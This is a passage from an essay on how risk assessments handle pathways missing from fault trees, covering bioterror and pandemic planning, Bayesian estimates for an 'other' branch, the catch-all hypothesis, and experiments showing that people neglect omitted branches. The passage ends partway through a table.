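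The way DHS presented its results hid the gap. It scaled the average risks of the 28 agents to add up to 1, which left no share of the risk for agents outside the list, and it did not report the scaling factor. The committee objected that this concealed the absolute risk, because a defence that cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third would have left every published number unchanged.

The committee's main criticism was of how DHS modelled the attackers. DHS had asked experts for the probability of each choice that terrorists might make, and treated those choices as random events, like the failure of a pump. But terrorists can observe a country's defences and adapt to them. The committee recommended modelling them as opponents who pick whatever best serves their goals, so that their choices are an output of the model instead of an input.

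Parnell and colleagues illustrate this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to the choice of target and another to the choice of weapon, and multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is weaker than it seems, because any one detailed scenario is improbable and the total over thousands of them can still be large. The better argument is that attackers look for whatever the defenders have neglected. If a government uses a list to decide what to defend against, leaving an attack off the list may make it more attractive, whereas a reactor failure doesn't become more likely because the engineers overlooked it.

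Better models of attackers would not complete the list either, since a model can only find the best of the options it includes. The committee had unanimously called for an improved version of the DHS assessment. DHS updated the assessment in 2008, but Parnell and colleagues thought that none of the changes affected their criticisms.

### Comparing risks instead of adding them up

Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy, assessed gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities, for the US government. The government had paused funding for some of this research in 2014. Casagrande (2016), who led the study, described its gaps in a presentation titled *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*.

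The biggest gap was in data on human error. Most potential laboratory releases start with a mistake, but Casagrande's team found almost no data on how often laboratory staff make mistakes, apart from some on animal bites, and had to borrow error rates from other industries. Casagrande concluded that the lack of data "prevented a rigorous assessment of absolute risk", so the study focused on how much riskier work with a modified pathogen was than the same work with the natural one.

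A comparison like this deals well with a shared error in the parameters, which was Casagrande's main problem, but much less well with missing pathways. Suppose a model gives the natural pathogen a risk of 1 unit and the modified one a risk of 10. If staff make mistakes five times as often as the model assumes, the risks become 5 and 50, and the ratio is still 10. But if the model omits a pathway that adds 10 units to both, the true risks are 11 and 20, and the ratio is only 1.8. If the missing pathway affects only the modified pathogen, the model's ratio is too low.

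Ratios also can't show whether an experiment is safe enough. As Casagrande pointed out, a hundredfold increase may matter little if the starting risk is tiny, and there was no agreed level of acceptable risk for comparison.

The study calculated that theft and other deliberate acts would be as dangerous as accidents if one succeeded every 50 to 200 years. Given how often such acts had happened in the past, Casagrande thought that security deserved as much attention as safety. This method is useful when nobody can give a pathway a good probability, but it only works for pathways that someone has thought of.

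The assignment also limited the study to influenza viruses and coronaviruses, although the study found that research on other pathogens could create a similar pandemic risk. Casagrande listed this omission among the study's shortcomings and called for a broader assessment.

### What planners expected from nature

Natural pandemics offer a better record than laboratory escapes, because several have occurred while governments had pandemic plans. Before 2003, those plans mostly covered influenza. When reports of a severe pneumonia came out of southern China early that year, many experts first suspected bird flu. The cause was a new coronavirus, and the disease, SARS, killed nearly 800 people. Of the three cases here, SARS is the closest to an unknown pathway. A list of pandemic threats written in 2002 would probably not have included a coronavirus, because the human coronaviruses known until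 then mostly caused colds.

By 2009, planners had spent several years preparing for H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Many expected the next pandemic to be severe and to start in Asia. A flu virus did cause a pandemic that year, but it was much milder, came from pigs, and was first detected in Mexico and the United States.

The coronavirus that appeared in 2019 should have been less of a surprise than SARS. Two related viruses had already caused deadly outbreaks, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had listed both as priorities. But many governments still planned mainly for flu. The British government's 2017 *National Risk Register* included new infectious diseases as a separate risk and expected one to cause up to 100 deaths, compared with up to 750,000 for pandemic flu. More than 200,000 people in Britain have since died of Covid-19.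 The register included the pathway but underestimated the deaths by a factor of about 2,000.

Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether that virus came from an animal or a laboratory, so it is unclear whether a model of natural pandemics or a model of laboratory escapes should have included it.

### Disease X

WHO allowed for unknown pathogens in February 2018, when it added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases, which guides research on vaccines, tests and treatments. A later WHO announcement, reproduced in The Indian Practitioner as *WHO to identify pathogens that could cause future outbreaks and pandemics*, defines Disease X as an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious international epidemic.

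Disease X is a residual branch with no assigned probability. It reminds readers that the list is incomplete and gives funders a reason to support vaccine methods and surveillance that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. But without a probability, nobody can add its risk to a total or compare it with the risk from Ebola. A funder who thinks unknown pathogens make up 5% of the risk and one who thinks they make up 80% can both endorse the list, though they ought to spend their money very differently.

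It is also unclear what counts as Disease X. Covid-19 fits the definition because its virus was previously unknown, but that virus is closely related to the one that causes SARS, so Covid-19 could equally count as a variation on something already listed. Because so few pandemics are on record, whether to include it makes a large difference to any estimate of how often Disease X appears.

The 2024 revision made the question less important by assessing whole families of pathogens. For WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), more than 200 scientists from over 50 countries assessed 28 families of viruses and one core group of bacteria, which together contain 1,652 pathogens. According to a WHO agenda, a separate expert group for each family had to decide whether the family contained any pathogen that could cause an international health emergency, and then propose representative "prototype" pathogens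 for researchers to study. The hope is that work on a prototype will also apply to its relatives, including undiscovered ones. Richard Hatchett, who heads CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, expected the approach to help the world respond to unforeseen variants and to unknown threats, which he called "pathogen X".

Listing viruses by family resembles the grid that Baum and colleagues used for nuclear war, which can include a pathway before anyone has seen an example of it. The three recent surprises give a rough idea of how much such a list helps. It would have covered the viruses of 2009 and 2019, since both belonged to families that experts already knew could cause serious epidemics. It is less clear that it would have covered the SARS virus, because many experts would probably have said no if asked in 2002 whether any coronavirus could cause an international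 emergency. The list still depends on people judging each family correctly from the members they know.

WHO's *Pathogens Prioritization* (2024) acknowledges gaps in the evidence on surveillance, transmission and virulence, but takes the consistent results across the expert groups as support for its method. This consistency is weak support for completeness because the groups followed the same procedure and faced similar gaps, so they could easily have made similar mistakes.

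In August 2025, Pandemic PACT (2025), a programme that tracks grants for research on infectious diseases, finished adding 19 pathogens to match WHO's new list. This will make it easier to see which of WHO's priorities are short of money. It can't show whether funders are spending enough on threats outside the list, because the revision still doesn't quantify them. Those threats would include a virus from a family that the experts did not assess, or a dangerous fungus, since the exercise covered only viruses and bacteria.

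## Can an "other" branch be given a probability?

Disease X is an "other" branch without a probability. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that such a branch could have one. In answer to critics of the *Reactor Safety Study*, they proposed adding a line to the analyst's list for all the scenarios that nobody had thought of, which makes the list complete by definition.

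Kaplan and Garrick admitted that adding an "other" category looks like a trick, but they saw merit in it because it replaces a vague worry with a question that evidence can help to answer, namely how probable that category is. Analysts always have at least one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet. If it had, they would have put it on the list. Kaplan and Garrick thought analysts should treat this like any other failure-free record and apply Bayes' theorem, which weighs each possible accident rate by how plausible it seemed beforehand and how well it fits the record.

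They also replied to people who concluded from the incomplete list that nobody should build reactors. Every alternative to a reactor has unlisted scenarios too, so incompleteness by itself can't favour one option over another. That is true, but the size of the unlisted part can differ between options, and it is probably smaller for a technology in wide use for a century than for one that is ten years old.

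### Eighty quiet years

Kaplan and Garrick give no numerical example for the "other" category, but the toy laboratory can serve as one. Suppose it has run for 80 years and the virus has never escaped. If escapes by unlisted pathways happen at a steady yearly rate λ, the chance of none in 80 years is e^(−80λ).

| True yearly rate of unlisted escapes | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
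| 0.4% (the forgotten burglary) | 73% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 3.75% | 5% |

A common convention is to rule out only rates that would make the record less than 5% likely. This gives an upper limit of about 3 divided by the number of years, here 3/80, or 3.75% a year.

A best estimate needs a prior, meaning a view of which rates were plausible before anyone looked at the record. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior when they have little to go on. For a rate like this one, it works as if the analyst had already seen half an event. The average estimate after 80 quiet years is therefore 0.5/80, or about 0.6% a year. (The 95% limit under this prior is 2.4%, somewhat lower than the 3.75% from the convention above.)

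The three pathways on the toy tree add up to 1% a year. Adding 0.6% for "other" gives 1.6%, which happens to be close to the true 1.4%, but no one could tell that from the record alone. The record is compatible with an "other" branch of almost zero and with one nearly four times as large as the three pathways combined. Bringing the upper limit down to 0.1% a year would take 3,000 quiet years.

Kaplan and Garrick would shorten the wait by pooling the records of similar plants. Forty laboratories with 75 quiet years each would provide the 3,000 years, if the laboratories are alike in the ways that matter. Nobody can do this for nuclear war, because there is only one world to observe.

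The half event in the numerator comes entirely from the prior. Someone who starts out thinking that every rate is equally likely gets 1/80, or 1.25%, which is twice as much. Someone more optimistic, whose prior is equivalent to half an event in 1,000 years, starts at 0.05% a year and only drops to 0.046% after eighty years of evidence. The result also depends on how the analyst draws the branch. Splitting "other" into "other accidents" and "other break-ins", and using the Jeffreys prior for both, gives 0.6% for each, which doubles the estimated unlisted risk without any new evidence.

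The world has also gone about 80 years without a nuclear war, so the same numbers apply, but here the limit of 3.75% a year is on the total risk from listed and unlisted pathways. Hellman's 1% and the 2% average from Barrett and colleagues are both below that limit. It doesn't indicate how much of the total risk comes from unlisted pathways.

### Is the zero real?

If analysts move every scenario onto the list as soon as it happens, however, the count for "other" will be zero no matter how dangerous the unlisted pathways are. Because that count is equally likely under every rate, it isn't evidence about the rate, and updating on it with Bayes' theorem leaves the prior unchanged.

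Suppose a system has 100 unlisted pathways to disaster, each with a 0.02% chance a year, so that together they cause a disaster in about 2% of years. Over 80 years there is an 80% chance of at least one disaster. If two occur and the analysts add both pathways to the list, 98 unlisted pathways remain, with a true rate of 1.96% a year. But the count for "other" returns to zero, so the formula gives 0.6%, less than a third of the true rate and the same estimate it would have given if no disaster had occurred.

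The remedy is to use the list as it stood on a given date and count later events that were not on it. SARS, for example, would probably count as one unlisted event against a 2002 list of pandemic threats, which would raise the numerator from 0.5 to 1.5 and triple the estimate. This is an improvement, but it requires an old list that someone wrote down.

The objection doesn't apply to disasters that have never happened. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, so no pathway has been removed from the "other" category for causing one, and the count of zero is accurate. The calculation is therefore soundest for disasters without precedent, but in those cases it limits the total probability instead of the probability of the "other" branch.

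### Working back from the total

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, accept that the total is easier to estimate than the unlisted part. They start with a belief about how likely a system is to fail from any cause, and subtract the risk that the model explains. On their fault tree, known and unknown causes meet at an OR gate. If the two are independent,

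PT = PK + PU − PK × PU

where PT is the total probability of failure, PK is the probability from known causes, and PU is the probability from unknown ones. Rearranging gives

PU = (PT − PK) / (1 − PK)

In Everett and Dezfuli's example, the model gives an average failure probability of 0.1, while experience with similar systems suggests 0.3. The formula gives a probability of failure from unknown causes of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Everett and Dezfuli treat both inputs as ranges instead of single numbers, and their simulation gives an average of 0.23. Unknown causes would be more than twice as likely as known ones to destroy the system.

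The simulation assumes that the uncertainties in PK and PU are correlated, so that if PK is higher than expected, PU is too. This would be right if the main uncertainty is about something that affects both, such as the quality of safety management. Everett and Dezfuli acknowledge that there is also a case for treating the two as independent, and that nobody can settle the question without knowing what the unknown causes are.

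Seeing the model's result should also change an analyst's belief about the total risk. To allow for this, the paper introduces a completeness factor, PK/PT, which is the share of the total risk that the analysis has found and averages 0.3 in the illustration. The table below skips the paper's full calculation and just divides the modelled 0.1 by various completeness factors.

| Share of the risk that the analysis found | Implied total | Implied unknown part |
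|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The modelled risk is the same in every row, but the unknown part varies by a factor of 36. This variation comes entirely from PT, or from the completeness factor, which is another way of expressing a belief about PT.

For rockets, the launch record is a decent source for that belief. Everett and Dezfuli note that the failure rates of launch vehicles have historically not fallen below around one in 200 launches, so a new design is unlikely to do better than, say, one in 500. If engineers model a new rocket and estimate a failure probability of one in 1,000, but the true figure is one in 200, unknown causes account for about four fifths of the risk. The committee that reviewed the Kansas laboratory argued similarly, though informally, when it noted that the risks estimated in the assessment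 were out of line with those of most complex industrial systems.

Everett and Dezfuli think needing a PT is hardly a constraint, because anyone without a belief about the total has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes. This seems too strong. I might know that two people wrote a list of hazards in an afternoon, and suspect that it is incomplete, without having any idea of the total risk. Nuclear war has the same problem on a larger scale, because there are no similar systems to compare it with. If we took Hellman's 1% a year as the total and the 2% from Barrett and colleagues as the known part, PU would be negative, which Everett and Dezfuli would take as a sign that the assumptions conflict.

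For some technologies, the ratio between early risk estimates and later accident records could be used to estimate PT. But the subtraction would still count underappreciated risks as unknown ones, which could mislead anyone deciding whether to fund a search for new pathways.

The method has two advantages. First, the analyst has to defend a figure for PU, whereas leaving the branch out amounts to setting PU at zero, the most optimistic assumption possible. Second, a run of successful flights lowers the estimated probability of a large unknown fault in the rocket, but changes almost nothing in a standard PRA.

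### When the argument itself is wrong

A very low estimate can be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with a missing branch. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the report's argument is sound. The probability that someone should actually believe is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

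where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only a one in 1,000 chance of happening. Multiplying these gives one in a million. The reader should believe in a risk 1,000 times higher than the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

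One in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite hospital studies in which about 1–2% of drug doses were wrong, even though lives depended on them.

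Two of their historical cases are effectively missing pathways, though they are not described that way. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which they understood the physics well enough to include. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years without accounting for the heat from radioactive decay. He could not have included it because nobody had discovered radioactivity yet.

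The correction matters only when the estimate is very low. If a model gives 10%, a small chance that its argument is flawed hardly changes the estimate. For example, the 2012 assessment of the Kansas laboratory put the risk of an escape at one in 46,000 a year. If there was a 10% chance that this analysis was badly wrong, and the risk in that case was the 2.4% a year from the 2010 assessment, the combined estimate would be about 0.24% a year, roughly 110 times the published figure. The 10% is my guess, but even a 1% chance would make the combined estimate about 12 times the published figure.

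Ord and colleagues agree that a flawed argument can generally exaggerate a risk as easily as understate it. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true probability can be only slightly lower and could be much higher, so nearly any alternative raises the average. They also think that combining independent arguments can help. If two such arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. The safety case for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had three layers of this kind. Any black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case the Earth's survival of similar black holes made by cosmic rays would be evidence of safety. If that was wrong too, dangerous black holes should already have destroyed old, very dense stars that still exist.

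The paper's formula also applies to the paper itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the reported probability of one in a billion rises to about one in ten million.

Ord and colleagues call P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, the hardest term to estimate, and in practice it decides the answer. In the example it was one in 1,000. If it were one in a million, the total would be two in a billion, which is close to the report's own estimate. An argument can be wrong while its conclusion is right, and the flaw alone doesn't show how often that happens.

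They found one such case in the safety analysis for an earlier American collider, which had put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion a year. The analysis relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only ever observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Correcting for this flaw, they estimated the risk at below one in a trillion a year, which was lower than the original limit. The same problem affects the zero-event calculation, because anyone able to count disasters that leave no survivors will always count zero.

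### Ord's one in thirty

In *The Precipice*, Ord later assigned a probability to an "other" branch for humanity as a whole. The book is about existential catastrophes, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction or a permanent collapse or dystopia. He puts the total risk over the next 100 years at about one in six. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (MichaelDickens, 2020) reproduces his breakdown, part of which is below.

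| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic (human-caused) risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |

In Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, only the "unforeseen" line is a residual branch. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* explains that the "other" line covers five causes Ord names: dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. His estimate for unforeseen risks is about a fifth of his total and over 30 times his estimate for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war.

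The main argument for giving an "other" branch a high probability is a thought experiment. Ord asks what scientists in 1930 would have put on a list of the coming century's dangers. They would have missed nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered fission until 1938. They would also have missed engineered pandemics and AI. This is good evidence that a list written today has gaps, but weaker evidence about the probability of catastrophe, because none of the dangers missing from the 1930 list has caused an existential catastrophe so far.

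MichaelDickens adds that the most recently discovered risks tend to have the highest estimates, and thinks the trend may continue with technologies nobody has invented yet. The essay also considers another explanation, that people may give high estimates to the risks they understand least and lower them as they learn more. Ord said in an interview that he would have put unforeseen risks higher if he didn't expect the world to take much better precautions by the time they arrive.

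It is hard to know what would make an estimate of this number right. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the risk from "unknown consequences" over a century at 0.1%, about 33 times lower than Ord's one in 30. Ord says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, but their figure is far outside even that range. The zero-event formula doesn't settle the matter, because its result depends on which record we use. Eighty years of modern technology without a catastrophe gives 0.6% a year, or 46% over a century. The 2,000 centuries that humanity has survived give about one in 4,000 per century. I wouldn't trust the long record for new technology, because it is mostly about asteroids and volcanoes, but the short one contains so little information that its result mainly reflects the prior. Ord's estimate lies between the two results, but the range is wide enough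 to include almost any number someone might propose.

### What does "something else" predict?

Philosophers of science call the "other" branch the catch-all hypothesis, and many of them think it can't have a proper probability. Abner Shimony introduced the term in 1970, and *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) traces the debate from there. Shimony wanted scientists to calculate probabilities only among the hypotheses a particular investigation is considering. Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 of the catch-all's "utter intractability", and thought scientists should compare the theories they have rather than estimate the probability that none of them is true.

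The difficulty is that Bayes' theorem requires knowing how likely the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true. A hypothesis gains support if it made the evidence likely and loses support if it made the evidence unlikely. Physicists in 1890 could ask how likely the evidence was under each of two rival theories of light, but not under a theory that nobody had formulated.

*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who thinks that 1% of dishes are infected with salmonella in a clean kitchen and 20% in a dirty one. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. The chance of this is one in ten billion in a clean kitchen and about one in 3,000 in a dirty one, so the evidence favours the dirty kitchen by a factor of more than three million. But the result is improbable under both hypotheses, and she begins to wonder whether her test strips are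 contaminated. If they were, all five tests would be certain to come out positive, so this new hypothesis makes the result 3,125 times more probable than the dirty kitchen does.

Suppose that before the tests she had given "something else" a 1% probability and split the rest evenly between clean and dirty. After five positive results, the probability of "something else" should be 98% if it made those results certain, but 0.006% if it gave them a one in a million chance. Until she thinks of the test strips, she has no way to choose between these figures. This also affects the other hypotheses, because the probabilities have to add up to 100%. She can calculate that a dirty kitchen is three million times as likely as a clean one, but not how likely a dirty kitchen is.

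Wenmackers and Romeijn conclude that the catch-all should have no definite probability. Their inspector either carries it through the calculation as an unknown or leaves it out, and makes only comparative claims. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she takes its probability out of the catch-all and works out how well it fits the evidence she already has. This avoids inventing a number, but it doesn't provide the total probability that somebody deciding whether to build a laboratory needs. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) also shows that their scheme loses an important guarantee of ordinary Bayesian reasoning, that it will settle on the true hypothesis given enough evidence. The paper offers a modified version that keeps a form of the guarantee.

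De Canson thinks the worry is exaggerated, because we can know something about the catch-all without knowing what is in it. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, and the only genres you can think of are novels and poetry, you can reasonably expect the book to be something else, even if you can't say what. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed likewise has a good reason to expect that today's will fail too. Many ordinary hypotheses are also just as hard to assign a probability to as the catch-all.

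I find this convincing for the rocket example, because the record of past launches is evidence about faults that nobody has identified. But it shows only that a catch-all can have a well-supported probability when there is a relevant track record, and we don't have one for nuclear war.

An "other" branch in a risk model is also easier to handle than an unknown theory of physics, because it predicts accidents at some rate. That prediction made the calculation for 80 quiet years possible. The philosophers' difficulty still applies to choosing the prior, since an analyst who doesn't know what the unlisted pathways are has little basis for deciding which rates are plausible.

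### What happens when the list grows?

An analyst who discovers a new pathway has to fit its probability in with those of the old ones. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this called reverse Bayesianism. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the rule as a requirement that the ratio between the probabilities of any two old events should stay the same when someone becomes aware of new possibilities.

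In the toy laboratory, suppose that the virus has escaped and the analysts want to know how. On their original list, the infected worker has a 50% probability, the ventilation 30% and the mislabelled sample 20%. Then someone thinks of burglary. If it accounts for 0.4 of the 1.4 percentage points of yearly risk, its share is 29%, and the others shrink to 36%, 21% and 14%, still in the ratio 5:3:2. This seems right, because thinking of burglary gives the analysts no evidence for one of the original causes over another.

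Other discoveries do change what the analysts should believe about the pathways they already knew. When they remembered the isolation rule, the infected-worker pathway fell from 0.5% to 0.1% a year while the ventilation pathway stayed at 0.3%, so the ratio went from 5:3 to 1:3. Or they might realise that burglars could get in through a badly fitted air duct, and conclude that contaminated air could get out the same way. De Canson lists several philosophers, including Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who reject keeping the ratios fixed as a general principle. It seems to me a reasonable default for unrelated pathways, but a poor one for discoveries about shared causes.

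The rule doesn't give the new pathway a probability either, and its original form doesn't cover a person's expectation of future discoveries. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that Karni and Vierø extended their approach to this "awareness of unawareness" in 2017.

Even with an "other" branch, it isn't obvious how discovering a new pathway should change the total. Suppose the toy tree has 1% for listed pathways and 0.6% for "other", and the analysts then find burglary at 0.4%. They could subtract the 0.4% from "other", which leaves 0.2% there and keeps the total at 1.6%. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off", and worried that each later theory would have less probability left to draw on. Alternatively, they could repeat the zero-event calculation. The record still has no unlisted escapes in 80 years, so "other" is 0.6% again and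 the total rises to 2%. Shaving off makes sense if the branch was a considered estimate of everything missing and burglary was part of what the analysts expected to find. But if they are surprised to have missed something so obvious, they should probably expect that they have missed other pathways too, and raise the probability of "other" instead.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson make a more basic objection to the catch-all, which is supposed to contain every possibility a person hasn't thought of. To make sense of it, the person would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities in order to subtract the familiar ones, and nobody has that. A modeller could add the branch for them with a probability of zero, but this only records what someone better informed would see. Steele and Stefánsson also want their theory to cover people who don't realise they are missing anything,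 and a catch-all describes such people badly.

Most of this is a weak objection to an "other" branch on a fault tree. The branch only has to cover every other way the virus could get out of the building, not every way the world might be, and it is clear enough what would count as an escape. The objection is stronger for Ord's unforeseen risks, because it is much less clear what would count as destroying humanity's potential.

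Steele and Stefánsson allow for vague possibilities. They think people can learn to recognise when they are likely to have missed something, and plan for it. Their main example is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Even its supporters accept that current science can't predict its global effects. A government could reasonably allow more for surprises there than when building another bridge, even if it can't name any of them. It would then know which project needs the larger "other" branch, but not how large either branch should be.

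## Do people notice what a fault tree leaves out?

The simplest way to estimate the probability of an "other" branch is to ask someone who knows the system. This works only if people can tell roughly how much a list of pathways leaves out. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly by removing branches from a tree and checking whether people raise their estimate for "other" to compensate.

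### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein ran the best-known experiment, using a fault tree for a car that fails to start (*Fault Trees*, 1978, reprinted 2012). *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Students had to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimate how many of the delays each branch caused.

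Two more groups of students saw trees with three of the named branches missing. The researchers told them, as they had told the first group, that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. If the students had noticed the gap, they would have moved the missing branches' share into "other". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

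| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | Share "other" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The third column adds up the shares that people with the full tree gave to "other" and to the branches missing from the pruned tree. The second group of students didn't see the battery branch, which students with the full tree considered the most common cause. This group still gave "other" little more than a third of the share in the third column. Most of the missing share went to the branches that people could see. On the first pruned tree, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

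Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to omissions as the students, which seems slightly harsh. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while the students moved only 16%. But the groups of mechanics were small, and the mechanics still failed to account for more than half of what was missing.

The experiment only compared the groups' estimates with each other. Nobody counted real breakdowns, so the 7.8% that students gave to "other" on the full tree could also be wrong.

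A second study found the same neglect, and also that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. The second finding is more worrying for a risk model because the error lowers the total estimated risk, rather than only moving risk from one branch to another as misjudged shares do.

Adding detail to the branches made little difference. People who saw only a branch's name could predict fairly well how important it would look with all its parts filled in. But people judged that the same problems caused about 30% more failures when they were presented as two branches instead of one.

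### Forgetting, ambiguity or trust?

People might sensibly give "other" a low probability because they assume that whoever drew the tree included the important causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they call credibility, against two others. One is availability, meaning that causes missing from the tree don't come to mind. The other is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. For instance, someone whose tree has no ignition branch might count a faulty ignition switch as a battery problem instead of putting it under "other".

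The researchers varied the credibility of the cover story that came with the tree. They had people generate causes, to isolate availability, and sort causes into categories, to measure ambiguity. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse where the categories were unclear. People had definite ideas about what a credible tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the neglect.

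If forgetting is the main problem, making people think harder about causes should help. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo had already tried this with managers in 1988. The managers also neglected missing branches, but less when they first had to come up with more causes themselves. This remedy only works for causes that people can think of.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general explanation. In *Support Theory* (1994), they argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

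P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. The important assumption is that unpacking a description into its parts generally increases its support. "An accident" gets less support than "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident", although both cover the same deaths. An "other" branch is about as packed as a description can be, so people should underrate it.

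*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors considered the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one.

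Another of their tests shows that the effect doesn't depend on forgetting. They asked each of 52 physicians in Tel Aviv to judge only one of four outcomes for a man who had suffered a heart attack.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
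| Total | 164% |

These outcomes are stretches of time, so the physicians could not have forgotten any of them. Naming one stretch was apparently enough to make it seem more likely. When medical students judged only whether a patient like this would survive the hospital stay or die during it, their average estimates were 78% for survival and 21% for death, which add up to 99%.

That last result makes an "other" branch harder to check. An analyst might ask one group for the probability that the cause is on the list, and another for the probability that it isn't. The two answers would probably add up to about 100% even if both groups had greatly underestimated the probability of "other".

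The effect can also change decisions. For a patient with a fever and a headache, 20% of medical students recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32% when it also listed four more serious ones.

### Is the whole too low, or are the parts too high?

Support theory predicts that estimates for the parts will add up to more than the estimate for the whole, but doesn't establish which is closer to the truth. In the Tel Aviv test, the estimate for the whole was probably closer, because physicians in every group gave estimates above the frequencies reported in the medical literature. Slovic and colleagues found that people tended to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. They thought botulism killed 183 Americans a year, for example, when the true figure was about two. A tree with many rare, vivid pathways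 could therefore produce a total that is too high. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who makes an audience more frightened by listing all the unlikely ways that buried nuclear waste could escape.

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) blames random noise instead of neglect. Suppose people judge a probability by recalling cases, and misread each case with probability d. If the underlying probability is P, their average estimate is

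(1 − 2d) × P + d

For an event and its opposite, the errors cancel and the estimates add up to 100%. For four outcomes, they add up to 100% plus 2d, and every further outcome adds another d. Noise of this kind matches the general pattern and makes rare events look too likely, but it doesn't fit the Tel Aviv numbers if d is the same for every outcome. An average estimate can't be lower than d, and the physicians' lowest was 14%, so d is at most 14% and the four estimates should add up to at most 128%. The 95% confidence interval for the actual total was 134% to 194%. Noise may be part of the explanation, but something else was also inflating the estimates.

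### The pull towards equal shares

The number of branches also affects the probabilities people assign. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every branch equal probability, then don't adjust far enough towards what they believe. They call this partition dependence, because the estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided. They demonstrated it in five studies. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still had it.

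*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such a judgment as a weighted mix of a person's support for an event and an equal share. The toy laboratory shows what this does to an "other" branch. Suppose the virus has escaped, and an analyst really believes there is a 10% chance that it got out by an unlisted pathway. With invented weights of 70% for the belief and 30% for equal shares, the analyst's answer is

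judged "other" = 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × (branches for "other" ÷ all branches)

| How the tree is drawn | Branches for "other" | Judged "other" |
|---|---|---|
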